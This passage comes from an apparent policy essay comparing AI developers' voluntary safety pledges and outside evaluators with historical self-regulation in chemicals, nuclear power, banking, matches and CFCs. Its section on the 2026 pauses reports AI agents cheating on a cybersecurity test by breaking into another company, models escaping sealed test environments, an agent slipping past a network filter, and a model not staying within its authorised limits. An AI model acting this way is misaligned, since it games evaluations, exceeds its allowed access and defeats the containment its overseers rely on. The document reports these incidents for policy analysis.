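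### Whether other companies followed Anthropic down

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from promises to pause.

It is difficult to blame version 3.0 for the changes rivals made before it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their competitor clauses about a year before Anthropic dropped its pause, and xAI and Google DeepMind loosened other provisions during 2025. Anthropic had broadened its escape clause earlier still, in October 2024, and its rivals may have copied that. They may equally have taken the idea from METR's 2023 proposal or reached it on their own, since they all faced the same competition. No company appears to have cited version 3.0 as the reason for a later change.

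Rivals might also copy the additions. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic did in its Risk Reports. Karnofsky hoped that outsiders would compare such reports and pressure companies that wrote poor ones, though he noted that the pressure would depend on how worried people were about AI.

### The pauses of 2026

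In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had accidents that made them stop some of their work. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had entered outside organisations' systems.

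OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

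OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

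These pauses are the best evidence for the third premise. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its competitors continued, although no law or treaty required it to. That is hard to reconcile with the view that companies always yield to commercial pressure.

But the companies were responding to accidents with their own systems. A developer whose agents attack another business risks lawsuits, lost customers and losing control of its own computers, so stopping may have been in its own interest. The third premise also requires restraint when most of the benefit goes to other people and nothing has visibly gone wrong yet. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and neither company made its pause depend on the other's. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to follow, or that a developer would hold back for a year while rivals passed it.

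### Who matched the promise of embedded evaluators

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises the three steps that Amodei proposed in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked development. Third, the coordination would extend to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

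Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, a step it could manage alone. He made the more burdensome steps depend on others. According to Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026), he said that actually slowing down would require coordination across the industry, with the government's permission under antitrust law, and ideally a global agreement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised to do the same as Anthropic on evaluators. He named the idea he was adopting and the person he had taken it from, which makes this one of the clearest cases of one developer copying another. Elon Musk wrote only that Amodei was right and did not commit xAI to anything.

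Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not match the pledge either. He referred instead to his July proposal for an American standards body, which the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. The body would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later compulsory for models sold in the United States. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. Infobae reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

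Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic would pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the closest access of any outside evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

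OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms of the Apollo agreement, which differ from those between Anthropic and METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each evaluation needs, including selected models, training data and contact with researchers |
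| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic may ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What employees tell the evaluators | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

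In thezvi's view, OpenAI chose credible evaluators and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. This suggests that the accord, as well as Anthropic's example, may have influenced its decision.

There were also signs of friction before the agreements. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators depend on employees who feel safe talking to them, whatever the reason for these dismissals.

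Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced evaluators with employee-level access by early December, but one competitor had partly matched Anthropic's promise within about two months. That is quick compared with regulation, but the promise concerns outside scrutiny, which can benefit a company's reputation. No developer had promised unconditionally to slow down, so rivals had no such promise to match.

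### Why matching needs verification

A company can match a rival's safeguards only if it knows what they are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment that depends on competitors applies, and that it will have to use its best judgement. The same problem affects clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards in response to rivals, since it may do so after wrongly concluding that a rival has become careless. Other companies would then see a real reduction and might lower their own safeguards too.

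Rivals can sometimes check one another directly. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models did less well against some attempts to bypass their safeguards. But both companies tested only public models, and both had released newer ones by the time they published. Such tests reveal little about unreleased models or the security of model weights, where the most important breaches might occur.

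If companies all judged whether the others were keeping their promises, a false alarm would be likely even if each judgement were fairly accurate. Suppose five companies are keeping their promises and each judges the other four, making 20 judgements in total. If each judgement has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If one shared verifier makes a single finding about each of the five companies, with the same 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the checks happen every quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 98% when the companies judge one another and 64% with the shared verifier.

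All these figures assume that errors are independent. If several companies misread the same ambiguous test together, the chance of at least one false alarm would be lower than calculated, and the shared verifier's advantage would be smaller.

Companies could reduce false alarms without a verifier by agreeing to act only when at least two of the four rivals found a breach. If the rivals' errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm in one round would fall to about 7%, lower than with the shared verifier. But a breach that only one rival noticed would go unanswered. The companies would also need a common rule and somewhere to compare their findings, which would be the start of a coordinating layer of their own.

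A shared verifier has weaknesses too. Everyone who relies on it may act on its mistakes, and if it depends on the companies for money or access, it may overlook real breaches. Even with better access, a scientific problem would remain. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could apply similar methods at two competing developers. But each company negotiated its own terms, and neither agreement gives METR access to the other developers whose conduct Anthropic and OpenAI would need to know about before they could safely match it.

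## Self-regulation in the chemical, nuclear and banking industries

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI started too recently for anyone to know whether they change what the companies do, but other industries have longer records of self-regulation. American nuclear utilities set up their own inspectorate in 1979, chemical companies adopted a common code ten years later, and in 2021 a group of banks promised to cut the emissions they finance. All of them accepted standards that went beyond the law. The nuclear inspectorate still operates, but the banks' alliance ended after four and a half years.

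### Why competitors join voluntary clubs

The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treat such arrangements as clubs in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006). Members must do more than the law requires, and in return they get a benefit that outsiders do not share, usually a better reputation with customers, regulators and neighbours. Outsiders still benefit from the cleaner air, but they cannot advertise membership. In the earlier example of five developers, the reputational gain also went only to adopters.

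A club can fail because its standards are so demanding that few firms join, or because firms join for the reputation and then don't meet the standards. To prevent such shirking, Prakash and Potoski propose outside audits, publication of the results and penalties. Without these, a club may attract the firms with the most to hide.

Most trade associations never try to police their members. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

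### Chemicals: Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

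The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which functions companies had to perform but set no pollution targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose how much and how, and using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had not expelled anyone for breaking the code.

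King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme was enough without sanctions. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these facilities, and between 130 and 160 of them belonged to the programme. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

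Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards, though the evidence for slower improvement is weaker. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all permanent differences between companies, partly because that method relies on companies joining or leaving, and few did during the period. But none of their analyses showed that membership sped up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, and after 1990 improvement sped up among non-members rather than members.

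Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company hurt the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' reputations, which was one of their reasons for joining, without making them cleaner than their competitors. This combination is worrying for AI because a pledge that reassures the public can also weaken the demand for stricter rules.

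The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies that join may differ from those that don't, so the study isolated the effect of membership by using regulatory pressure over pollution, which makes a company more likely to join but should not affect its accidents directly. It estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

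Incentives may explain why a code would do more to prevent explosions than routine pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from daily emissions and may never notice it. If AI developers respond the same way, voluntary commitments should do most to prevent failures that visibly hurt the developer.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, which seems to be the remedy that club theory recommends. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its facilities, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found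 no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

The most likely reason is that the auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, and left the choice of goals to the company. Yet Potoski and Prakash found in 2005 that American facilities certified under ISO 14001, an international standard whose audits also check management systems, had cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care's certification followed the same model, so it remains unclear why its results were different.

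The programme also became less strict as it spread abroad. *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian collection on private governance, notes that chemical associations in many countries copied Responsible Care without making it a condition of membership.

### Nuclear power: inspectors, insurers and a regulator

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear utilities realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Barnett and King quote the first chairman of the industry's new inspectorate: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees took the title of the best-known study of the industry from this remark. *Hostages of Each Other* presents nuclear self-regulation as a surprising success.

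The inspectorate is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged since 1979. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 INPO staff and experienced operators from other utilities evaluates each plant. The teams watch crews respond to simulated problems, examine maintenance and training, and judge whether managers put safety first. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help but often sets them above the legal minimum.

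At the end of the visit, INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced) and privately tells the utility's chief executive the rating. The utility must say how it will fix the problems identified in the written report, and the next team checks whether it has. If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive and, if necessary, its board.

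INPO's last resort is to suspend the utility's membership. It had never needed to do so by 2007, but the threat was serious because suspension would limit the utility's ability to buy insurance. The industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's evaluations to decide whether a plant is insurable. Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect makes utilities insure one another. Each therefore has a direct financial reason to want the others inspected.

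INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant and which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two bodies work separately, and INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, though it encourages plants to let the NRC read them. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require a utility to report, it must make sure the NRC hears of it. King and Lenox note that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

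Nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic emergency shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

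INPO's contribution to this can't be measured the way King and Lenox measured Responsible Care, because every American operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own trade body, NEI, credits the utilities' safety culture and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO.

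Even this double layer of checks can fail. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel reactor vessel. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts that NRC inspectors had prepared an emergency order to close the plant in autumn 2001, but senior officials held off, partly to spare the owner the expense. INPO later described the case as a defining moment for the industry and blamed it in part on a weak safety culture at the plant.

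### How the nuclear model went abroad

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators elsewhere drew the same lesson that American utilities had drawn from Three Mile Island. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which adopted INPO's method of peer review. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), members must host a review every four years and a separate review of their corporate headquarters every six.

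*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, describes how INPO and WANO work together. INPO's headquarters in Atlanta also houses the WANO centre that serves North America, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some Chinese plants. All the stations this centre serves now report the same data, so INPO can compare a reactor in South Africa directly with one in Illinois. INPO also lends staff to WANO's other centres. After Russia invaded Ukraine, several utilities moved from the Moscow centre to the one in Paris, and WANO is now setting up another in Shanghai.

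WANO is the most encouraging example here of companies managing a global danger themselves. Operators in rival states inspect one another's plants, though no treaty obliges them to. But WANO sets requirements for its members and sends inspectors to check on them, so it is a private coordinating body rather than a case of companies copying one another. It also works alongside governments, which license reactors and report to one another on their plants under a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety. WANO cannot close a dangerous plant, so closing one depends on how strong the national regulator is.

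### Banking: an alliance that its members could leave

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and the backing of the UN Environment Programme. Its members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. They also had to set interim targets for 2030 or earlier, starting with the most polluting sectors, and publish their progress. At its peak the alliance had more than 140 members with about two fifths of the world's banking assets, which made it one of the most widely adopted voluntary commitments in any industry.

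*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses detailed records of loans by European banks to compare banks that had made a net-zero commitment with banks that had not. Committed banks lent less to the sectors they had targeted, but the other banks made similar cuts. The committed banks also did not charge polluting companies noticeably more, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

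As with Responsible Care, the firms that joined were disproportionately large and exposed to pollution, and they benefited from joining, in this case through better environmental and social responsibility ratings. The study covers only the first few years of a commitment that runs to 2050, so it can't rule out later effects. It also provides little evidence about American banks, which were the first large group to leave.

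Political opposition in the United States had been building since at least October 2022, when 19 state attorneys general demanded documents about the alliance from the six largest American banks. Republicans in Congress accused financial firms of forming a "climate cartel". The legal theory was that competitors who agree not to lend to an industry are organising an illegal boycott. No court appears to have ruled that the alliance broke antitrust law, but a member bank could expect years of investigations and lost business with hostile state governments.

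The threat also exposed a weakness in the alliance's design. Each bank set its own targets, which helped its lawyers argue that the banks had not conspired. But this also meant that no bank could count on a competitor to turn down a loan it had refused. Closer coordination would have made the banks' promise more valuable, but it would also have increased their legal risk.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five large American banks followed by 7 January 2025, and the biggest Canadian banks soon after. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's climate target, but HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its members had voted to close it, though its guidance remained available.

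The five-developer example with reputational gains shows how one exit can cause others. When all five belong, each gets 18 by staying and 16 by leaving alone. If politicians impose a penalty of 3 on one member for belonging, that member does better by leaving. The other four then each get 12 whether they stay or leave. If one of them also leaves, the remaining three each get 6 by staying and 8 by leaving, even though nobody has threatened them.

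Some of the real departures fit this pattern. Barclays said it left because, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans. The American exits are harder to interpret, because all six banks faced the same political pressure and could have decided to leave independently. Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate goals. If membership had made little difference to lending, leaving may have made little difference too, but the episode shows that widespread adoption can disappear within a year.

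### Which conditions AI developers meet

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The companies, joined by outside auditors from 2005 | INPO staff and other utilities' operators | Mainly the banks themselves | Mainly the developers, with outside evaluators at some |
| Who can punish | The association, which was reluctant to expel anyone | INPO, with an insurer and a regulator behind it | The alliance, by removing a bank that was free to leave anyway | Authorities in the EU and some American states, for legal duties only |
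| What outsiders threaten | Stricter regulation and public hostility | Closure of plants | At first criticism for doing too little, later legal action for belonging | New laws and loss of public trust |
| Outcome | No clear gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents | Large safety gains, shared with the regulator | No distinct change in lending, then collapse | Wide but uneven adoption, with weaker promises to pause |

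King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who understand the industry but do not belong to it. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which presents King's research, similarly finds that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation and on either pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. INPO had all of these, as well as conditions that no association can create for itself.

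One condition was a small membership. INPO inspected 66 sites belonging to 26 utilities, few enough for their chief executives to know one another. AI developers easily meet this condition, since only about ten companies train the most capable models. But all the American utilities answered to the same national regulator, while the leading AI developers are spread across countries that distrust one another.

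It is less certain that AI developers share a reputation the way nuclear utilities did. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring new rules for all developers, at least within the same country. But a nuclear utility had little to gain from another's accident, because government regulation limited competition between them, while an AI developer might win customers when a rival's system fails. AI developers also have reason to hide the methods that an inspector from a rival company would most need to see.

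The oil industry faced the same difficulty after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, when a presidential commission asked whether drilling companies could build something like INPO. The commission wanted self-policing only as "an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Another Oil & Gas Journal article listed the obstacles as a fragmented industry, varied technology, antitrust concerns and fears for proprietary information. AI developers are similar in number to nuclear utilities, but their secrecy and rivalry are more like those of oil companies. INPO now faces this problem with start-ups that design new reactors. Gallier reports that INPO is drafting non-disclosure agreements so that some of these firms will talk to it, and that it has had little contact with others.

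AI developers have made the most progress on inspection. METR's six researchers at Anthropic have unusual access for outsiders. But INPO had about 360 staff in 2007, roughly 13 for each member, and a budget of $81.6 million. It visited every American nuclear plant and judged them all against industry-wide standards. An evaluator who checks an AI developer against its own framework is closer to the auditors of Responsible Care, who took each chemical company's goals as given. Most AI developers' frameworks have low scores, which suggests that their goals are often modest.

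These schemes differ most in what a company loses by leaving. A utility that fell out with INPO risked losing its insurance and, ultimately, its permission to operate. A bank that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost little, and after 2024 American banks had more to fear from staying. An AI developer that abandons a voluntary pledge is in a position closer to the bank's. American developers don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model, and insurers don't appear to require them to join an industry body. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can usually rewrite the framework first.

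Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would come closest to the nuclear arrangement. Once testing became compulsory, a developer that resigned from the body would still have to submit its models for testing to sell them in the United States. But that requirement would come from American law, and it would not apply to a developer that sells its models only in other countries.

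## Copied restraint between trading competitors: matches, CFCs and carbon

Long before AI, governments that wanted to restrain an industry faced foreign competitors their laws could not reach. A few countries acted first to restrict white phosphorus matches, the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and each later became the subject of a treaty.

### Poisonous matches and the export trade

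Nineteenth-century manufacturers used white phosphorus to make matches that would strike on any surface. The phosphorus poisoned many of their workers, causing a disease of the jawbone known as "phossy jaw". Surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw.

Most governments first tried regulation, such as rules on ventilation, mouthwash and dental inspections. According to the American Bureau of Labor (1910), workers kept falling ill even in factories that followed the rules. Finland banned white phosphorus in 1872, and Denmark passed a ban in 1874. The Danish government thought employers would find a ban less burdensome than stricter regulation, because they could make safe matches in the same factories. Over the next 35 years, Denmark had no known case of the disease.

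Switzerland's ban on white phosphorus took effect in January 1881, but it was repealed in 1882 because people complained about the poor quality of the safe matches. The French state later found a better substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide. The state match monopoly had good reason to switch because it had to pay for its workers' illness and had no domestic competitors. France banned white phosphorus in 1897, and Switzerland reinstated its ban the next year.

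Exporting countries were more reluctant. A Swedish parliamentary commission unanimously recommended a ban in 1891, and the lower chamber passed one in 1897. The upper chamber resisted, mainly because members thought that there was no effective substitute and that a total ban without an international agreement would seriously damage exports. According to Larson's *Match Industry*, Sweden banned domestic sales of phosphorus matches from July 1901. Factories kept making them for export, and 17 Swedish workers developed the disease between 1902 and 1906.

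Leading manufacturers in Bohemia also wanted to give up white phosphorus but feared foreign competition, especially from Japan. In Belgium, commercial interests blocked a ban in 1880. Ten years later the government introduced regulations so burdensome that by 1895 the manufacturers favoured a ban, provided other countries adopted one too, as a player in an assurance game would.

### What the Bern Convention changed

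In 1905 and 1906 governments met in Bern to negotiate a common ban. According to a question put to the British government (Hansard, 1905), the first draft was conditional on the assent of all the countries and of Japan. Seven countries signed the final treaty in September 1906, but Japan and Britain did not. Britain had also abstained in 1905.

The table compares what countries did on their own with when they signed or joined the treaty. The treaty dates come from the record *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

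| Country | Its own measures | Signed or joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ban in 1872 | 1921 |
| Denmark | Ban passed in 1874 | 1906 |
| Switzerland | Ban in force in 1881, repealed in 1882, reinstated in 1898 | 1906 |
| France | Ban in 1897 | 1906 |
| Netherlands | Ban in 1901 | 1906 |
| Sweden | Ban on home sales from 1901, with exports still allowed | 1920 |
| Britain | Ban passed in 1908, in force from 1910 | 1908 |
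| United States | Prohibitive tax passed in 1912 | Never |
| Japan | Limit on the amount of phosphorus | 1921 |

Five of the seven original signatories had little left to give up. Denmark, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands already had bans, and Luxembourg made no matches. The other two were Germany and Italy. The group resembles the small coalition in Barrett's model, whose members would gain even if nobody else joined.

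The treaty had more influence on countries that joined later. In December 1908 the British government told the House of Lords that its bill to prohibit white phosphorus matches had originated in the Bern conference (Hansard, 1908). The home secretary had said in March that he did not think British manufacturers were ready to give up white phosphorus, but by the time of the bill they had agreed to it, according to an MP quoted in Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*. The bill also barred imports, and the company that held the British licence for the French substitute let its competitors use it for the same royalty it paid. Both measures probably made the change easier to accept.

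Members had to ban imports and sales as well as manufacture, so every country that joined closed a market to exporters of poisonous matches. Sweden and Japan shared the Indian market, and Japan dominated the Chinese one. India joined in December 1919, and the loss of its market may have given both exporters a reason to join. Sweden joined in April 1920, Japan in October 1921 and China in December 1923.

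Another likely reason is that a new international body urged countries to join. *Phosphorus in Matches* (New Zealand Herald, 1924) reports that the International Labour Conference of 1919 asked its members to join the treaty, and that 13 countries had done so since. If the treaty had depended on Japan, as the 1905 draft proposed, it could not have started until 1921. But going ahead without Japan left Japanese workers exposed for years. Belgium did not join until 1922, even though its manufacturers had said in 1895 that they would accept a common ban.

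### The American tax

The United States stopped making white phosphorus matches without joining the treaty. Bureau of Labor investigators visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories in 1909 and found that 65% of the workers were exposed to the poison. One company had already put a safe match on the market. It worked well, and the company's president said it cost less than 5% more to make, but the company withdrew it because the public did not know about the danger and would not pay extra.

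The company that owned the American patent on the substitute offered to share it with its rivals if the government banned white phosphorus. Two other large manufacturers said they would gladly follow any uniform law. These companies would change together but not alone, even though the difference was less than 5%.

The U.S. Congress (1912) taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, high enough to end their production. It used a tax because many lawyers doubted that the federal government had the power to regulate factories directly. The Bureau of Labor's *List of Industrial Poisons* (1912) credits the law mainly to the American Association for Labor Legislation, the American branch of the group that had brought about the Bern conference.

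The American case shows that a country can copy a treaty's rule without joining the treaty. This was easier for the United States than for Sweden because American manufacturers sold mainly at home, where Congress could make the same rule apply to everyone. Swedish manufacturers competed in markets that the Swedish parliament did not control, so a national law was not enough. Companies in both countries needed an authority that covered the market they competed in.

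### Spray cans and the limits of following the leader

CFCs are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They called for a boycott of CFC sprays such as deodorant and hairspray.

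Some companies then gave up CFCs before any national law required them to. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), SC Johnson broke with the rest of the industry by selling sprays without CFCs and advertising against those that contained them. Other companies followed, and almost every American spray manufacturer had switched by the time the federal government acted in 1978.

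This is one of the best examples of companies copying one another's restraint. It succeeded, unlike the safe match, because the alternative propellants were cheaper than CFCs and because customers knew about the danger and feared it would harm them. Match buyers faced little of the risk that factory workers did. The companies were also responding to local bans in Oregon and two American cities.

The federal ban on CFC propellants began to take effect in October 1978. Other countries soon restricted CFC sprays, though accounts differ on how many. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) names Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) gives a more precise account of the position that autumn: Sweden was to start its ban in June 1979, Canada had relied on voluntary reductions while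 it prepared rules, and the Netherlands required only a label. The European Economic Community limited CFC production and use in 1980, but most of Europe kept using CFCs in sprays.

European manufacturers sold CFC-free sprays in the United States while insisting at home that no alternatives existed. Cheap alternatives and a successful example abroad were therefore not enough to spread the ban to Europe.

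The American ban also did not cover most other uses. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 as sprays changed, but other uses gradually grew, and by 1987 production was back to about its 1974 level. The early bans had delayed the problem's growth but not stopped it, partly because refrigerator and air-conditioner manufacturers disputed the science and argued that alternatives were unsafe or unavailable.

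### How the Montreal Protocol changed incentives

In 1985 governments agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. In 1986 an alliance of American companies that made or used CFCs announced its support for international limits, partly because the companies feared that the United States would otherwise impose stricter rules on them alone.

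About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to a Clinton White House summary, its original terms required members to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and related gases per person had an extra ten years to comply.

These limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, stop exporting CFCs to them. They also had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to protect its CFC industry would lose much of that industry's export market.

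The earlier example of five developers can illustrate such a rule if the five are treated as countries. Without trade limits, a country that refuses while the other four adopt gets 16, compared with 10 if it joins them. If a country that refuses loses 2 for every member that stops trading with it, losing four trading partners lowers its payoff from 16 to 8, so it does better by joining. But if only two others have adopted, it does better by refusing, which gives it 4 rather than 2.

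Trade limits therefore work only once enough countries have joined, so the protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. The example leaves out the trade that members themselves give up. A member would be tempted to keep trading with outsiders, which the treaty prohibited.

Poorer countries had another objection. They had done little to cause the damage and wanted refrigerators as cheap as those the rich countries had enjoyed. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to alternatives. According to Andersen and colleagues, many of the factories using these chemicals in developing countries belonged to multinational companies based in member countries or exported goods to member countries. Those factories had little to gain from remaining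 outside the treaty.

The protocol's limits also became stricter. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly reviewed the evidence and the available alternatives, and some of the engineers came from companies that had promised to stop using CFCs. Members used the panels' findings to amend the treaty five times between 1990 and 2016, adding new chemicals, and to bring forward existing deadlines six times. Every UN member state had ratified the protocol by 2009, and by 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. The ozone layer should recover during this century if countries continue to comply.

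### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

A sceptic could say that the CFC treaty succeeded because CFCs turned out to be easy to give up. In Mexico, for example, the spray industry led its own transition because the alternatives were much cheaper. If substitutes caused most of the fall in CFC use, the treaty deserves less credit, and copying might have been enough if governments had waited a few more years.

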